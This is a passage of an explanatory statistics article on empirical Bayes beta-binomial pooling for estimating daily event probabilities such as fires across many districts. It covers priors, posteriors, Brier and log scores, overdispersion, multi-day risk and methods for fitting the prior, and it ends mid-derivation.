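# Empirical Bayes beta-binomial pooling for daily event probabilities across many locations

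## Forecasting a rare daily event in many places

Empirical Bayes beta-binomial pooling is a method for estimating how likely an event is in each of many places when each place has only a short history. It moves the event's observed frequency in each place toward the average across places. How far it moves the frequency depends on how long that place's history is and how much the places differ. The name "empirical Bayes" goes back to a 1956 paper by Herbert Robbins, and statisticians have since applied the idea to batting averages, surgical deaths and crime rates.

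The forecaster's task is to state the probability that an event will happen in each location on each coming day. Fires are one example. *Risk Is Not the Target* (Caron, Guyeux and colleagues, 2026) used daily fire counts from 2017 to 2023 for six weather zones of Alpes-Maritimes, a department in south-east France. These counts become yes-or-no records if each zone's day is coded as 1 when it had at least one fire and 0 when it had none. Violent incidents can be coded the same way and can be extremely rare. *The geometry of conflict* (Schincariol, 2026) used monthly deaths in grid cells about 55 kilometres wide, and only 0.2% of the observations were above zero. That percentage would be even lower if the same data were split into days.

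A yes-or-no forecast leaves out how large the event is. ACLED's *CAST methodology* describes the Conflict Alert System, which forecasts the number of violent events in each province over four-week periods, and *Next-Generation Conflict Forecasting* (2025) presents a model that estimates the probability and magnitude of violence together. Caron and colleagues object to any use of event probabilities to measure wildfire risk. They argue that fire services need to know how many vehicles and hours they will need each day, and that whether a fire starts depends too much on chance to show how dangerous the day was. This objection is fair for staffing, but weaker for decisions that depend on whether a fire starts at all, such as closing a forest to walkers for the day. The role of chance is also a reason to forecast probabilities, and to judge those forecasts over many days.

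### What a short record can tell

In an invented region of 200 districts, the average district has a fire on 2% of days. This long-run share is the base rate. District A had fires on 0 of 30 observed days, district B on 3 of 30, and district C on 30 of 300. The task is to estimate the probability of a fire in each district tomorrow.

The simplest estimate for each district is its own frequency, which is 0% for A and 10% for both B and C. Statisticians call this no pooling because each estimate uses only that district's data.

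An estimate of zero is plainly too low for A. A district with a true probability of 2% a day has a chance of 0.98 to the power of 30, or about 55%, of getting through 30 days without a fire, so A's month without one is not unusual. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) discusses a common rule of thumb for such cases, the "rule of three", which says that after n trials without the event, 3/n is an approximate upper 95% confidence bound on its probability. For A that bound is 10% a day, five times the base rate, so it would make a poor forecast. In one of the paper's examples, none of 167 patients given a new contrast agent for X-rays has a serious reaction. The rule gives a bound of 1.8%, which is twelve times the known risk of the old agent. The new agent's true risk is above zero and probably far below the bound, but the results from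 167 patients are not enough on their own to determine where in between it lies.

Another old fix is Laplace's rule of succession, which adds one imaginary event and one imaginary non-event to the record. It gives A a probability of 1/32, or 3.1%. This is no longer zero, but it puts A above the average district after a month without fires. The estimate is too high because the rule starts by treating every probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely, which gives a district with no history a 50% chance of fire. *Base Rates and Reference Classes* (2021), a chapter from a forecasting course, criticizes the rule on the same grounds, noting that it would have given the first American president a 50% chance of resigning. The chapter suggests starting from a wider class of similar cases. For A, the other 199 districts are such a class.

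District B has a different problem, which is that a single fire moves its estimate by 3.3 percentage points, more than the whole base rate. One more fire would have put its frequency at 13.3%, and one fewer at 6.7%. District C has the same frequency, but its estimate deserves far more trust because a single fire moves it by only a third of a point.

Chance is also more likely to mislead when many districts are compared. Suppose that all 200 had the same 2% probability of a fire each day. After 30 days, about 109 would have had no fire, and about four would have had three or more. Any ranking of the most dangerous districts would reflect only chance. Holsbø and Perduca (2018), in *Shrinkage estimation of rate statistics*, found a milder version of this in Norwegian figures for violent crime. Small towns were concentrated at both ends of the ranking, and towns with high rates in 2015 had, on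 average, lower ones in 2016.

### From complete pooling to partial pooling

The opposite policy is complete pooling, which combines all the records and gives every district the same 2% estimate. This estimate is very stable because it rests on thousands of district-days, but it is wrong for C. At 2% a day, C would have had about six fires in 300 days, and it had 30. If the days are independent, chance would almost never produce such a gap. C is more dangerous than the average district, and a fire service that used the common estimate would underprepare there every day.

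Real data contain such differences too. Holsbø and Perduca note that the Norwegian town of Hasvik, which had the highest rate of violent crime in 2016, has never ranked especially low since 2008, so its position cannot be all luck. Schincariol gives an example of how too much smoothing can distort a forecast. For the first half of 2023, Views, a leading conflict forecasting system, predicted more than seven deaths in each of 19 grid cells around the border of Kenya and Somalia, but only seven cells reached that level. Schincariol compares the forecast to a blurred picture, with violence spread from the worst cells into their neighbours.

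A case study on the website of Stan, a programming language for statistical models, describes the two policies as opposite assumptions about variation. Complete pooling assumes that the places do not vary at all, while no pooling assumes infinite variation, so that data from 199 districts would not help estimate the probability in the 200th. Both assumptions are hard to believe. In the case study's example of 18 baseball players with 45 turns at bat each, no pooling gives estimated chances of a hit ranging from 17% to 40%, although no player had managed 40% over a whole season for about 30 years. Complete pooling gives all 18 the same 27%, although the long records of other players make equal ability very unlikely.

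Partial pooling takes a weighted average of the two estimates, giving a location's own frequency more weight as its record gets longer. Holsbø and Perduca applied it to the Norwegian towns, using population instead of days. The estimate for Hasvik, which has 1,054 inhabitants, fell from 1.8% to 1.2%. The estimate for Selbu, a small town with the lowest rate in the country, rose from 0.17% to 0.24%. The estimate for Oslo, which has more than 650,000 inhabitants, hardly changed. In the invented region, the method adds the equivalent of 50 days with one fire to each district's record, which gives estimates of 1.25% for A, 5% for B and 8.9% for C. B and C no longer have the same estimate because B's 30 days get less weight than C's 300.

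### Prior, posterior and signal

The 50 extra days come from a reference record, which lists whether the event happened on past days in many locations, here the 200 districts. The record has to include days without the event in their true proportion, and fire datasets often do not. In *A Retrospective Benchmark of Spatiotemporal Covariates for Daily Active-Fire Detection* (2026), a study of conservation areas in the Brazilian savanna, the "no" cases are a constructed sample of places and dates without a detected fire, because nobody records the absence of fire directly. Such a sample can help a researcher rank days by danger, but its share of fires cannot serve as a base rate because it depends on how many "no" cases the researcher chose to draw.

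The forecaster uses the reference record to derive a prior, which describes what one should believe about a district before looking at its own history. The prior is a distribution because districts differ. In the example, the fitted prior is a beta distribution, a curve over the probabilities from 0 to 1 whose shape depends on two numbers, here 1 and 49. Its mean is 2%. According to this curve, about 39% of districts have a daily probability below 1%, about 8% have one above 5%, and roughly one of the 200 districts has one above 10%. B's 10% therefore looks suspicious, because true probabilities that high are much rarer than months with unusually many or few events by chance. Combining the prior with the district's own days gives the posterior distribution, whose mean is the pooled estimate.

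Updating a prior to a posterior uses conditional probability, the probability of one thing given that another is true. When a disorder is rare, the probability of having it given a positive test can be very different from the probability of a positive test given the disorder. Winkler and colleagues describe a screening programme for metabolic disorders in which the newborn daughter of one of them was the first baby to test positive, after about 13,000 correct negatives. They put the frequency of the disorder at 1 in 250,000, the chance that an affected baby tests positive at 99.9%, and the chance that a healthy baby does so at 1 in 14,000. Among 3.5 million newborns, about 14 would have the disorder, and nearly all of these would test positive, along with about 250 healthy babies. Only 14 of the 264 positives would be real, so the probability of the disorder given a positive test is 5.3%.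 The positive result was strong evidence because it raised the probability from 0.0004%, but the disorder was still unlikely.

A blood test of this kind is a signal, meaning information that is available before the outcome is known, is somewhat related to it, and is often wrong. For fires, one signal is Météo des Forêts, a service of the French weather office that maps fire danger for each department on a four-level scale, up to two days ahead. For conflict, one is WRI's *Conflict Forecast* (2024), whose page carries a warning that half of the tool's conflict predictions are false positives. An alarm that is right half the time is still very informative where conflict breaks out in only a few places out of a hundred.

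A signal that is already a probability may still need correcting. In *AI4Fire*, Zhao, Xiong and colleagues (2026) asked six large language models for the probability of fire, using a test sample that excluded many of the cases without fire. All six were less well calibrated than a simple prior based on the calendar month. Forecasts are well calibrated when the stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that about 5% of the days with a 5% forecast turn out to have a fire. When the researchers added the sample's share of fires to the prompt, the four proprietary models were no longer clearly worse than the monthly prior on the Brier score, a measure of forecast error, but the two models with public weights still were. A wrong base rate therefore seems to explain much of the proprietary models' poor performance.

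A forecaster can use a signal to sort locations, or single days in single locations, into strata, which are groups treated as alike. For example, one stratum could be all district-days on which the danger map was at its highest level. Each stratum can then have its own base rate and its own prior.

### Two scores for a probability

A single day cannot prove a forecast of 2% right or wrong, but a scoring rule can compare forecasts over many days by assigning each day a penalty and averaging the penalties. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast p and the outcome y, where y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. For a 2% forecast of a fire, the penalty is 0.02² = 0.0004 on a day without a fire and 0.98² = 0.9604 on a day with one. The log score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecast gave to the actual outcome. For the same forecast, this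 penalty is −ln(0.98) ≈ 0.020 on a day without a fire and −ln(0.02) ≈ 3.91 on a day with one.

| Forecast | Brier, no fire | Brier, fire | Log, no fire | Log, fire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 1 | 0 | infinite |
| 2% | 0.0004 | 0.9604 | 0.020 | 3.91 |
| 10% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.105 | 2.30 |

Lower is better on both scores, though some authors flip the sign so that higher is better. *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) cites an influential paper by the statisticians Tilmann Gneiting and Adrian Raftery as an example. Both scores are proper, which Gneiting and Raftery (2005) define in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* to mean that forecasters get their best expected score by stating the probability they really believe, without exaggerating or hedging.

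If A's true probability is 2%, the no-pooling forecast of 0% raises the expected Brier penalty by only 0.0004 per day compared with the correct forecast, because an error in the probability adds its square to the expected penalty. On the log score, however, the same forecast receives an infinite penalty on the day of A's first fire.

Older Brier scores need halving before they are compared with modern ones. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, added the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain", so the original scale runs from 0 to 2. In Brier's example, it rained on 3 occasions out of 10, and a constant forecast of 30% scored 0.42. The modern score is 0.21, which is the base rate minus its square. The same formula explains why scores for rare events look so good. With a base rate of 2%, a forecast of 2% every day in every district scores 0.0196, even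 though it does not distinguish between districts. Hoessly (2025), in *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models*, warns that a lower score on one dataset than on another does not show which model is better. Scores are comparable only when the forecasts cover the same locations and days.

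## The beta-binomial model and the pooled estimate

The estimates of 1.25%, 5% and 8.9% for districts A, B and C come from a model with two levels. The upper level describes how districts differ. Each district has its own daily probability of fire, p, and the model treats p as a random draw from a beta distribution with hyperparameters α and β. The lower level describes chance within a district. Given p, each day brings a fire with probability p, independently of the other days, so the number of fires y in n days follows a binomial distribution:

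- p ~ Beta(α, β)
- y, given p ~ Binomial(n, p)

The resulting distribution of y is the beta-binomial. According to Elmore's *Modeling Sums of Exchangeable Binary Variables* (2020), J. G. Skellam proposed it in 1948 and used it on counts of associated chromosomes in plants of the mustard family.

The beta density is proportional to p^(α−1) × (1−p)^(β−1). Its mean is μ = α/(α+β), and the sum M = α+β is the prior strength. Its variance is μ(1−μ)/(M+1), so a larger M with the same mean describes districts whose event probabilities are more alike. The example's Beta(1, 49) prior has a standard deviation of just under 2 percentage points. A Beta(10, 490) prior has the same mean of 2% but a standard deviation of 0.6 points.

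### From prior to posterior

Bayes' rule multiplies the prior density by the probability of the observed record. For a district with y fires in n days, that probability is proportional to p^y × (1−p)^(n−y). The product is

p^(α+y−1) × (1−p)^(β+n−y−1),

which has the same form as the prior. The posterior is therefore Beta(α+y, β+n−y). Statisticians call a prior with this property conjugate, and it reduces the updating to addition: each fire adds 1 to α and each day without a fire adds 1 to β. District A's posterior is Beta(1, 79), B's is Beta(4, 76) and C's is Beta(31, 319). Only the totals matter. The model gives the same posterior whether B's three fires came in one week or ten days apart.

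The mean of the posterior is

(α + y) / (M + n),

and this is the pooled estimate. It is also the probability of a fire tomorrow. If p were known, that probability would be p, and since p is uncertain, the forecaster averages it over the posterior. Other summaries of the same distribution would make worse forecasts. A's posterior is highest at p = 0, so a forecaster who chose the single most likely value would be back at the 0% that the method was meant to replace. As Holsbø and Perduca point out, the posterior mean has the smallest expected squared error, which makes it the natural choice under the Brier score as well.

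Since α = Mμ, the same formula can take the form of a weighted average:

(α + y) / (M + n) = [n/(n+M)] × (y/n) + [M/(n+M)] × μ

The first term is the district's own frequency times its weight, and the second is the prior mean times the remaining weight.

| District | Fires and days | Own frequency | Weight on own frequency | Pooled estimate | Posterior standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
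| A | 0 in 30 | 0% | 0.375 | 1/80 = 1.25% | 1.2 points |
| B | 3 in 30 | 10% | 0.375 | 4/80 = 5.0% | 2.4 points |
| C | 30 in 300 | 10% | 0.857 | 31/350 = 8.9% | 1.5 points |

Pooling moves B's estimate five-eighths of the way from 10% to the prior mean of 2%, but moves C's only one-seventh of the way. A district's own frequency and the prior have equal weight when n equals M, which is 50 days here. If one more of B's 30 days had a fire, its pooled estimate would rise by 1.25 percentage points, while its raw frequency would rise by 3.3.

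The posterior also gives the uncertainty in each estimate. The chance that B's true probability exceeds 10% is only about 4%, although its observed rate is 10%. For C, the chance is about 22%. A had no events during the month, but there is still roughly a 20% chance that it is more dangerous than the average district.

The two policies that partial pooling replaces are the extremes of the formula. As M approaches zero, the estimate approaches the local frequency, and as M grows without limit, every district gets the prior mean. Agresti and Hitchcock (2005), in *Bayesian inference for categorical data analysis*, trace the first extreme to the geneticist J. B. S. Haldane, who proposed α = β = 0 in 1948. With that choice, a record like A's leaves an improper posterior, whose density does not integrate to a finite number. They also discuss two popular default priors: α = β = 1, which yields Laplace's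 rule, and α = β = 0.5, named after Harold Jeffreys. Both are weak, but their mean of 50% is far too high for a rare event, so they would pull B's estimate the wrong way, from 10% up to 12.5% and 11.3% respectively.

The weights also explain the Norwegian crime estimates. Holsbø and Perduca fitted a prior with α of about 5 and β of about 917. They describe this as adding 922 inhabitants, five of them criminals, to each town. The weight on a town's own rate is therefore 53% for small Hasvik and 99.9% for Oslo.

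### Overdispersion

The model also predicts how counts should vary across districts before anyone looks at a particular one. Averaging the binomial probability of y fires over the beta prior gives the marginal distribution,

P(y) = C(n, y) × B(α+y, β+n−y) / B(α, β),

where C(n, y) is the number of ways to choose y days out of n, and B is the beta function, the constant by which one divides the beta density to make it integrate to 1. For y = 0 and α = 1 this simplifies to β/(β+n). In the example, the chance that a randomly chosen district has no fire in 30 days is 49/79, or 62%. If all districts shared one probability of 2%, it would be 54.5%.

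The difference is easier to see in the expected numbers of districts, if all 200 had 30-day records:

| Fires in 30 days | One shared 2% probability | Beta(1, 49) prior |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 109.1 | 124.1 |
| 1 | 66.8 | 47.7 |
| 2 | 19.8 | 18.0 |
| 3 | 3.8 | 6.6 |
| 4 or more | 0.6 | 3.6 |

Both columns average 0.6 fires per district, but the column for the prior has more districts at both ends. This extra variation, called overdispersion, arises because the prior includes many districts with a fire probability below 2% and a few with a much higher one.

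Its size follows from splitting the variance of y into two parts. The first is the average variance within a district, which is the mean of np(1−p) over the prior. The second is the variance between districts, which is n² times the variance of p. Adding them and collecting terms gives

Var(y) = nμ(1−μ) × [1 + (n−1)ρ], with ρ = 1/(M+1).

*Estimating Epidemic Rate Parameters* (Goldwasser, 2026) uses this form for simulated death counts in an epidemic. The part before the bracket is the ordinary binomial variance, and the bracket is the factor by which differences between districts inflate it. The correlation between any two days in the same district is ρ. The days are correlated because a fire on one day is evidence that the district is dangerous, which makes a fire on any other day more likely.

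In the example ρ is only 1/51, or about 0.02, but the formula multiplies it by n−1, so the variance is 1.57 times the binomial variance over 30 days and 6.9 times over 300 days. District C's count is almost ten standard deviations above the mean expected if all districts shared a probability of 2%. But under the Beta(1, 49) prior, a district has about a 0.9% chance of at least 30 fires in 300 days, so one or two such districts among 200 would be normal. When n = 1, the bracket equals 1 and the variance is the same as the binomial variance, so a record with a single day from each district contains no information about how much the districts differ, however many districts it covers.

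The same pattern appears in records of 38,495 families with at least eight children in 19th-century Saxony, which Hjort (2026) reanalysed in *Overdispersed and Markovian Children*. If every child had the same probability of being a girl, about 192 of these families should have had eight boys and about 117 eight girls. The actual numbers were 264 and 161, and a beta-binomial model predicted 256 and 161. The fitted prior strength was about 85, so the formula gives a variance 8% above the binomial one, which agrees with the data. Hjort calculates that an excess this small would only begin to stand out with about 750 families.

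However, overdispersion does not prove that the probability differs between families. Hjort found an equally good fit with a model in which each child's sex depends slightly on the previous child's. More generally, Lindsey and Altham state in *Analysis of the human sex ratio by using overdispersion models* that totals alone cannot distinguish varying probabilities from changes within a family. Daily fire records preserve the order of events, so a forecaster can at least check whether fires cluster in time.

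### The chance of an event over several days

Under the model, the probability of at least one fire in A over the next 90 days is 53%. Compounding the pooled daily estimate of 1.25% gives 68%, which is too high. That calculation puts the chance of 90 days without a fire at 0.9875 to the power of 90, or 32%.

The error lies in treating 1.25% as A's known probability when it is an average over many possible ones. The model's answer takes the days in order. Tomorrow passes without a fire with probability 79/80. If it does, the posterior becomes Beta(1, 80), and the chance that the second day is quiet too is 80/81. The third factor is 81/82, and so on up to 168/169. In the product

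79/80 × 80/81 × 81/82 × … × 168/169

everything cancels except 79/169, which is 47%. Each quiet day is further evidence that A is safe. After 89 of them, the estimate for the last day would be 1/169, or 0.6%, less than half of what it was at the start. The simple calculation leaves out this learning because it uses 1.25% on every day, whatever has happened before.

For any posterior Beta(a, b), the probability of no event in m days is

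b/(a+b) × (b+1)/(a+b+1) × … × (b+m−1)/(a+b+m−1),

and the probability of at least one event is 1 minus this product. The gap grows with the length of the forecast:

| Days ahead | At least one fire in A, model | At least one fire in A, 1.25% treated as known |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.25% | 1.25% |
| 7 | 8.1% | 8.4% |
| 30 | 27.5% | 31.4% |
| 90 | 53.3% | 67.8% |
| 365 | 82.2% | 99.0% |

The shortcut is harmless over a week, but over a year it makes a fire in A look almost certain, although the evidence is one month without a fire. Any error in the chance of at least one event is always an overestimate. This is because the probability of no event in m days, (1−p)^m, is convex in p, so its average over an uncertain p is higher than its value at the average p.

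The expected number of fires is 90 × 1.25%, or about 1.1, in both calculations. But because the days share one unknown rate, the fires are concentrated in the cases where A turns out to be a dangerous district. Those cases contain several fires each, while the others may contain none. A service can therefore use the simple calculation to budget by the expected number of fires, but not to find the chance of a fire-free season.

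The figure of 68% would be right if the service wanted to know the chance of a fire tomorrow in at least one of 90 districts, all with A's record. Each district has its own probability, so a day without a fire in one does not change the estimate for another. Compounding 1.25% over the 90 districts is therefore correct, as long as the fires do not have a common cause such as a heatwave.

A district with a long record has a less uncertain daily fire probability, so the model's multi-day probability is closer to the one from compounding the daily estimate. For district C over 30 days, the model gives a 93.1% chance of at least one fire, and compounding the daily estimate of 8.9% gives 93.8%.

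Forecasts of nuclear war have the same difficulty, with much larger consequences. If experts put the probability of a nuclear war in the coming year at 1%, compounding this over a century gives a 63% chance of at least one war. But the experts are uncertain about the annual risk, and they should lower their estimate after decades of peace. If a Beta(1, 99) distribution describes their uncertainty, the chance of at least one war in the century is 50%. The contrast is starker at 5% a year, where compounding gives a 0.6% chance of a century without war and a Beta(1, 19) distribution gives 16%.

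Assuming a constant rate also causes errors when converting a century's risk to an annual risk. Someone who starts from a 50% risk per century will infer an annual risk of 0.7%, whereas the Beta(1, 99) forecaster, who gives nearly the same risk for the century, puts next year's risk at 1%. These figures are less reliable than those for district A because the forecaster has no record of comparable worlds to fit the prior strength to and has to choose it by judgement. The underlying risk may also change a great deal in a hundred years, which the model doesn't account for.

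### When the Poisson-gamma fits better

The beta-binomial model treats each day as either having an event or not. When a day can have several events and their number matters, the usual counterpart is the Poisson-gamma model. It treats the number of events as Poisson with a rate λ per day, and λ as a draw from a gamma distribution, so the marginal distribution of the count is negative binomial. *Modeling Bounded Count Environmental Data Using a Contaminated Beta-Binomial Regression Model* (2025) notes that the beta-binomial plays the same role for the binomial as the negative binomial does for the Poisson.

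The gamma-Poisson and beta-binomial models give nearly the same results for rare events. *Models for Binary Responses* explains that the binomial approaches the Poisson when there are many trials and the probability is small. With a gamma prior equivalent to one fire in 50 days, the expected rates for A, B and C are 1/80, 4/80 and 31/350 fires a day, the same numbers as in the beta-binomial table. The chance of at least one fire in A over 90 days is 52.9%, compared with 53.3% under the beta-binomial.

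The beta-binomial and Poisson-gamma models give different results when events are common. If fires are independent, a district that averages two a day has at least one on about 86% of days, and a district that averages four has at least one on about 98%. The yes-or-no record barely distinguishes these districts, although the second needs twice as many crews. The Poisson-gamma model is better here because it uses the counts. It is also better when the observation time is not a whole number of days, since a rate can apply to any length of time. But it assumes that events within a day are independent once the rate is fixed. If one lightning storm starts five fires, the counts exaggerate the evidence, and the yes-or-no record is safer.

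Some problems need both a beta-binomial and a Poisson-gamma model. *Beta-binomial/gamma-Poisson regression models for repeated counts with random parameters* (2010) covers counts of successes when the number of trials also varies. In the fire example, a Poisson-gamma model could describe how many fires start, and a beta-binomial model could describe the share that grow large.

### When the logistic-normal fits better

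The other main alternative keeps the binomial but replaces the beta distribution with the assumption that the log-odds of the event, ln(p/(1−p)), follow a normal distribution across locations. Agresti and Hitchcock credit Tom Leonard's work in the 1970s with promoting this logistic-normal prior. Its posterior has no simple formula, so a computer has to evaluate an integral for each location, but this takes little time today. The model is also more flexible than the beta-binomial. Temperature, vegetation or the previous day's alarm can enter as terms in a regression on the log-odds, and correlated normal terms can make the probabilities in neighbouring districts similar. *A Family of Generalized Linear Models for Repeated Measures* (2011) calls the beta distribution a very natural choice for a single binary outcome but finds that it does not combine well with normal random effects.

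The two priors also differ near zero. The Beta(1, 49) density is highest at p = 0, which implies that fires almost never happen in many districts. The logistic-normal density always falls to zero at p = 0. The beta is therefore more plausible if some districts are mostly lake or bare rock, and the logistic-normal is more plausible if every district has enough dry vegetation to burn.

The choice of prior makes little difference to tomorrow's forecast. A logistic-normal prior with the same mean and standard deviation as Beta(1, 49) gives 1.4% for A instead of 1.25%, and the same 5.0% for B. Over 90 days, however, it raises the estimated chance of at least one fire in A from 53% to 61%, because it implies fewer districts that are nearly free of fires. The 90-day estimate is therefore considerably less certain than the daily one. Elmore reports a related criticism by Kuk, who worked on birth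 defects in laboratory animals and found that the beta-binomial tends to underestimate the risk of at least one affected animal in a litter.

We cannot tell from short records which prior is right. With 30 days per district, the beta prior predicts that 124 of 200 districts will have no fire, and the logistic-normal prior predicts 122. With 120 days, the predictions are 58 and 48, which differ enough for the data to begin to favour one prior. A forecaster who needs probabilities for a whole season should fit the prior to long records where they exist, or give the results under both priors.

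Simulations and reviews do not clearly favor either the beta-binomial or the logistic-normal model. *A beta-binomial model respecting randomization* (2026) cites several simulation studies in which the beta-binomial did well at combining clinical trials where events were rare. *Methods for meta-analysis and meta-regression of binomial data* notes that earlier authors have recommended the logistic-normal for combining proportions, but that critics often see no justification for its normality assumption.

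Harrison (2015), in *A comparison of observation-level random effect and Beta-Binomial models for modelling overdispersion*, tested what happens when the analyst picks the wrong model. Harrison simulated the hatching of lizard eggs, with diet as a predictor, and generated the extra variation between clutches either from a beta distribution or from normal noise on the log-odds. With weak overdispersion, equivalent to a prior strength of 10, both models recovered the true effect of diet. With very strong overdispersion, equivalent to a prior strength of 0.5, estimates were far off when the model didn't match the data. The true effect was 0.6, but the normal model applied to beta data gave an average estimate of 2.2 in a test with three lizard populations, and the beta-binomial applied to normal data gave an average of 0.3 in a test with ten.

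A prior strength of 50 is at the harmless end of this range. However, the eggs in Harrison's simulations hatched far more often than fires break out, and the simulations measured the effect of a predictor rather than the probability for each place. Harrison recommends fitting both models and comparing their estimates, because a large disagreement suggests that at least one model is misspecified.

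## Fitting the prior from a reference record

A forecaster can estimate the hyperparameters α and β from the reference record by the method of moments or by maximum likelihood. The method of moments can be done on a calculator, but it suits records in which every district has the same number of days. Maximum likelihood also works when the number of days differs between districts, though it requires a computer.

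### The method of moments

The method of moments chooses the prior that reproduces the mean and the variance of the local frequencies. Dividing the beta-binomial variance by n² gives the variance of a frequency:

Var(y/n) = [μ(1−μ)/n] × [1 + (n−1)ρ], with ρ = 1/(M+1).

The first bracket is the chance variance. Solving for ρ gives the estimator. For a reference record of 200 districts with 30 days each, the steps are:

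1. Compute each district's frequency, then the mean m and the variance s² of the 200 frequencies. Here m = 0.02 and s² = 0.001025.
2. Divide s² by the chance variance, m(1−m)/n = 0.0196/30 = 0.000653. The ratio is 1.569.
3. Subtract 1 and divide by n−1, which gives ρ = 0.569/29 = 0.0196. In one line, ρ = [n s²/(m(1−m)) − 1]/(n−1).
4. Convert ρ to the prior strength, M = 1/ρ − 1 = 50. Then α = mM = 1 and β = (1−m)M = 49.

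Some software leaves out the correction for chance. *Estimate the shape parameters of a beta by fitting a beta-binomial distribution* documents an R function whose moment option treats the variance of the observed frequencies as the variance of the true probabilities. In the example, this gives an M of about 18 instead of 50 and raises district B's estimate from 5% to 7%. Even if all 200 districts were identical, the option would return an M of about 29 from 30-day records. According to a comment in the documentation, the option works better on baseball players with more than 100 turns at bat, whose averages contain less chance variation. The function uses maximum likelihood by default, which does not have this problem.

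### Maximum likelihood

Maximum likelihood chooses the α and β that make the whole reference record most probable. Each district's count has a beta-binomial probability, and the model treats the districts as independent, so the log-likelihood is a sum over districts:

ℓ(α, β) = Σ [ln B(α + yᵢ, β + nᵢ − yᵢ) − ln B(α, β)] + constant.

Here yᵢ and nᵢ are the fires and days of district i, and the constant does not depend on α or β.

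Suppose a forecaster had started with the same prior in every district and updated it each day. In each district, the forecast probability of a fire on a given day would have been (α + fires so far)/(M + days so far). Apart from the constant, the likelihood is the product of the probabilities these forecasts gave to what happened. Maximum likelihood therefore picks the prior that would have given the forecaster the best total log score on the reference record.

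No formula gives the maximum, so a computer searches for it. The search starts from a rough guess, such as the moment estimates, and changes α and β until both derivatives of ℓ are zero. Skeptric's *Pooling Proportions with Empirical Bayes* (2022) works through an example with 14 simulated groups of 14 to 471 trials, whose true probabilities came from a Beta(10, 20) distribution. The search took six steps and found Beta(10.3, 18.4). The likelihood fell quickly as the centre of the prior moved away from its true value, but only slowly as the prior strength M rose, so data determine M much less precisely than the mean. However, the tutorial then estimates each group's probability by the posterior mode, which would give district A 0% again.

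Records of unequal length are the main reason to prefer maximum likelihood. With ρ = 1/51, the variance of a local frequency is 0.001025 after 30 days and 0.000448 after 300. In an estimate of the mean, a district with 300 days should therefore get about 2.3 times the weight of one with 30. A simple average of the frequencies would weight the two districts equally, and a pooled count of fires would give the longer record ten times the weight. The right weights depend on ρ, which the forecaster does not know yet. A moment estimator can handle this by alternating between updating the weights and the estimates, but maximum likelihood does not require this alternation because each district enters the likelihood with its own nᵢ.

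With equal records, the choice of method matters less. In *Estimation of Parameters in the Beta Binomial Model*, Tripathi, Gupta and Gurland (1994) calculated that the moment method's large-sample efficiency relative to maximum likelihood was at least 92% with five trials per unit and at least 82% with ten. Their calculations covered means from 10% to 90% and prior strengths of at most 10, so they do not include an event as rare as the fires. For the running example, approximating the counts by a negative binomial gives an efficiency of about 82%, so moment estimates from 200 districts are about as precise as maximum likelihood estimates from 165. Hjort found that both methods gave similar results for the Saxon families, which all had the same number of children.

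### When the fitted prior strength is infinite

If s² in the example were below 0.000653, the estimate of ρ would be negative. No beta prior has a negative ρ, because a beta-binomial's variance can't be smaller than the binomial variance, as *Generalised Score Distribution* (2022) points out. The closest valid fit is ρ = 0, which makes M infinite and turns partial pooling into complete pooling. Every district, even one with C's record, would then get an estimate of 2%.

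Maximum likelihood fails in much the same circumstances. When events are rare, the beta-binomial approaches the negative binomial, and *Existence and uniqueness of the maximum likelihood estimator* proves that the negative binomial's likelihood equations have a unique solution if and only if the sample variance exceeds the mean. Otherwise, a Poisson distribution with no variation between units fits the data better (*Loss Data Analytics*, 2018). *The Bayes Factor Against Equiprobability of a Multinomial Population* (Good, 1975) states a similar condition for counts in several categories, and *Compound Multinomial Likelihood Functions are Unimodal* (Levin and Reeds, 1977) proves the underlying conjecture that the likelihood has a single peak.

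The failure is common in small records because very few events carry the information about M. What separates differing districts from identical ones is how often two fires fall in the same district. Take a reference record of only 20 districts with 30 days each and 12 fires in total. Identical districts would produce about 3.5 such pairs on average, and districts that differ according to Beta(1, 49) would produce about 6.8. The moment estimate then depends on where one or two fires happened:

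| How the 12 fires fall | Pairs in the same district | Fitted M | Estimate for 3 fires in 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 districts with two, 6 with one | 3 | infinite | 2.0% |
| 1 with three, 1 with two, 7 with one | 4 | 198 | 3.1% |
| 1 with three, 2 with two, 5 with one | 5 | 88 | 4.0% |
| 1 with four, 8 with one | 6 | 57 | 4.8% |

A record with 12 fires gives an infinite M about 20% of the time if the districts differ as Beta(1, 49) implies, and about 63% of the time if they are identical. An infinite M from such a record is therefore only weak evidence that the districts are alike. With 200 districts that differ in this way, the chance of an infinite M is below 1%.

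Other models show the same behaviour. *On the Need for Spatial Random Effects in Bayesian Regression Models* (2026) reports an estimated between-group variance of zero in 131 of 7,200 simulated datasets, though it used a normal model instead of a beta-binomial. *Bayesian Estimation of Negative Binomial Parameters with Applications to RNA-Seq Data* (2015) shows that small changes to a sample of five counts can greatly alter the estimated overdispersion.

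The best remedy is a larger record. Longer histories help especially, since 30 days contain 435 pairs of days and 120 days contain 7,140. If no more data exist, the forecaster can average over the plausible values of M instead of using only the most likely one. *Rgbp* (Tak, Kelly and Morris, 2016) describes software that does this approximately. The software starts with a flat distribution for 1/M and estimates the average weight on the prior mean, M/(M+n), which is always strictly between 0 and 1. For the first row of the table, with the mean held at 2%, exact averaging gives a weight of about 70% instead of 100%. The estimate for a district with three fires in 30 days would then be about 4.5% instead of 2%.

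A forecaster can also add a penalty to the log-likelihood. *Maximum softly-penalized likelihood for mixed effects logistic regression* (2022) does this for the logistic-normal model, with a penalty that rules out both zero and infinite variance. The default penalty in one common R program rules out only zero. Another option is to take M from a similar region with a longer record. All these remedies bring in an assumption from outside the data, so computing the forecasts under several values of M is worthwhile when the record is small.

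### Why one day per location is not enough

The variance formula already implies that one day per location gives no information about M, and the likelihood proves it. With n = 1, the count y is either 1 or 0. The beta-binomial probability of a fire is

B(α+1, β)/B(α, β) = α/(α+β) = μ,

and the probability of no fire is 1 − μ. If F of k locations had a fire, the likelihood is

L(α, β) = μ^F × (1−μ)^(k−F).

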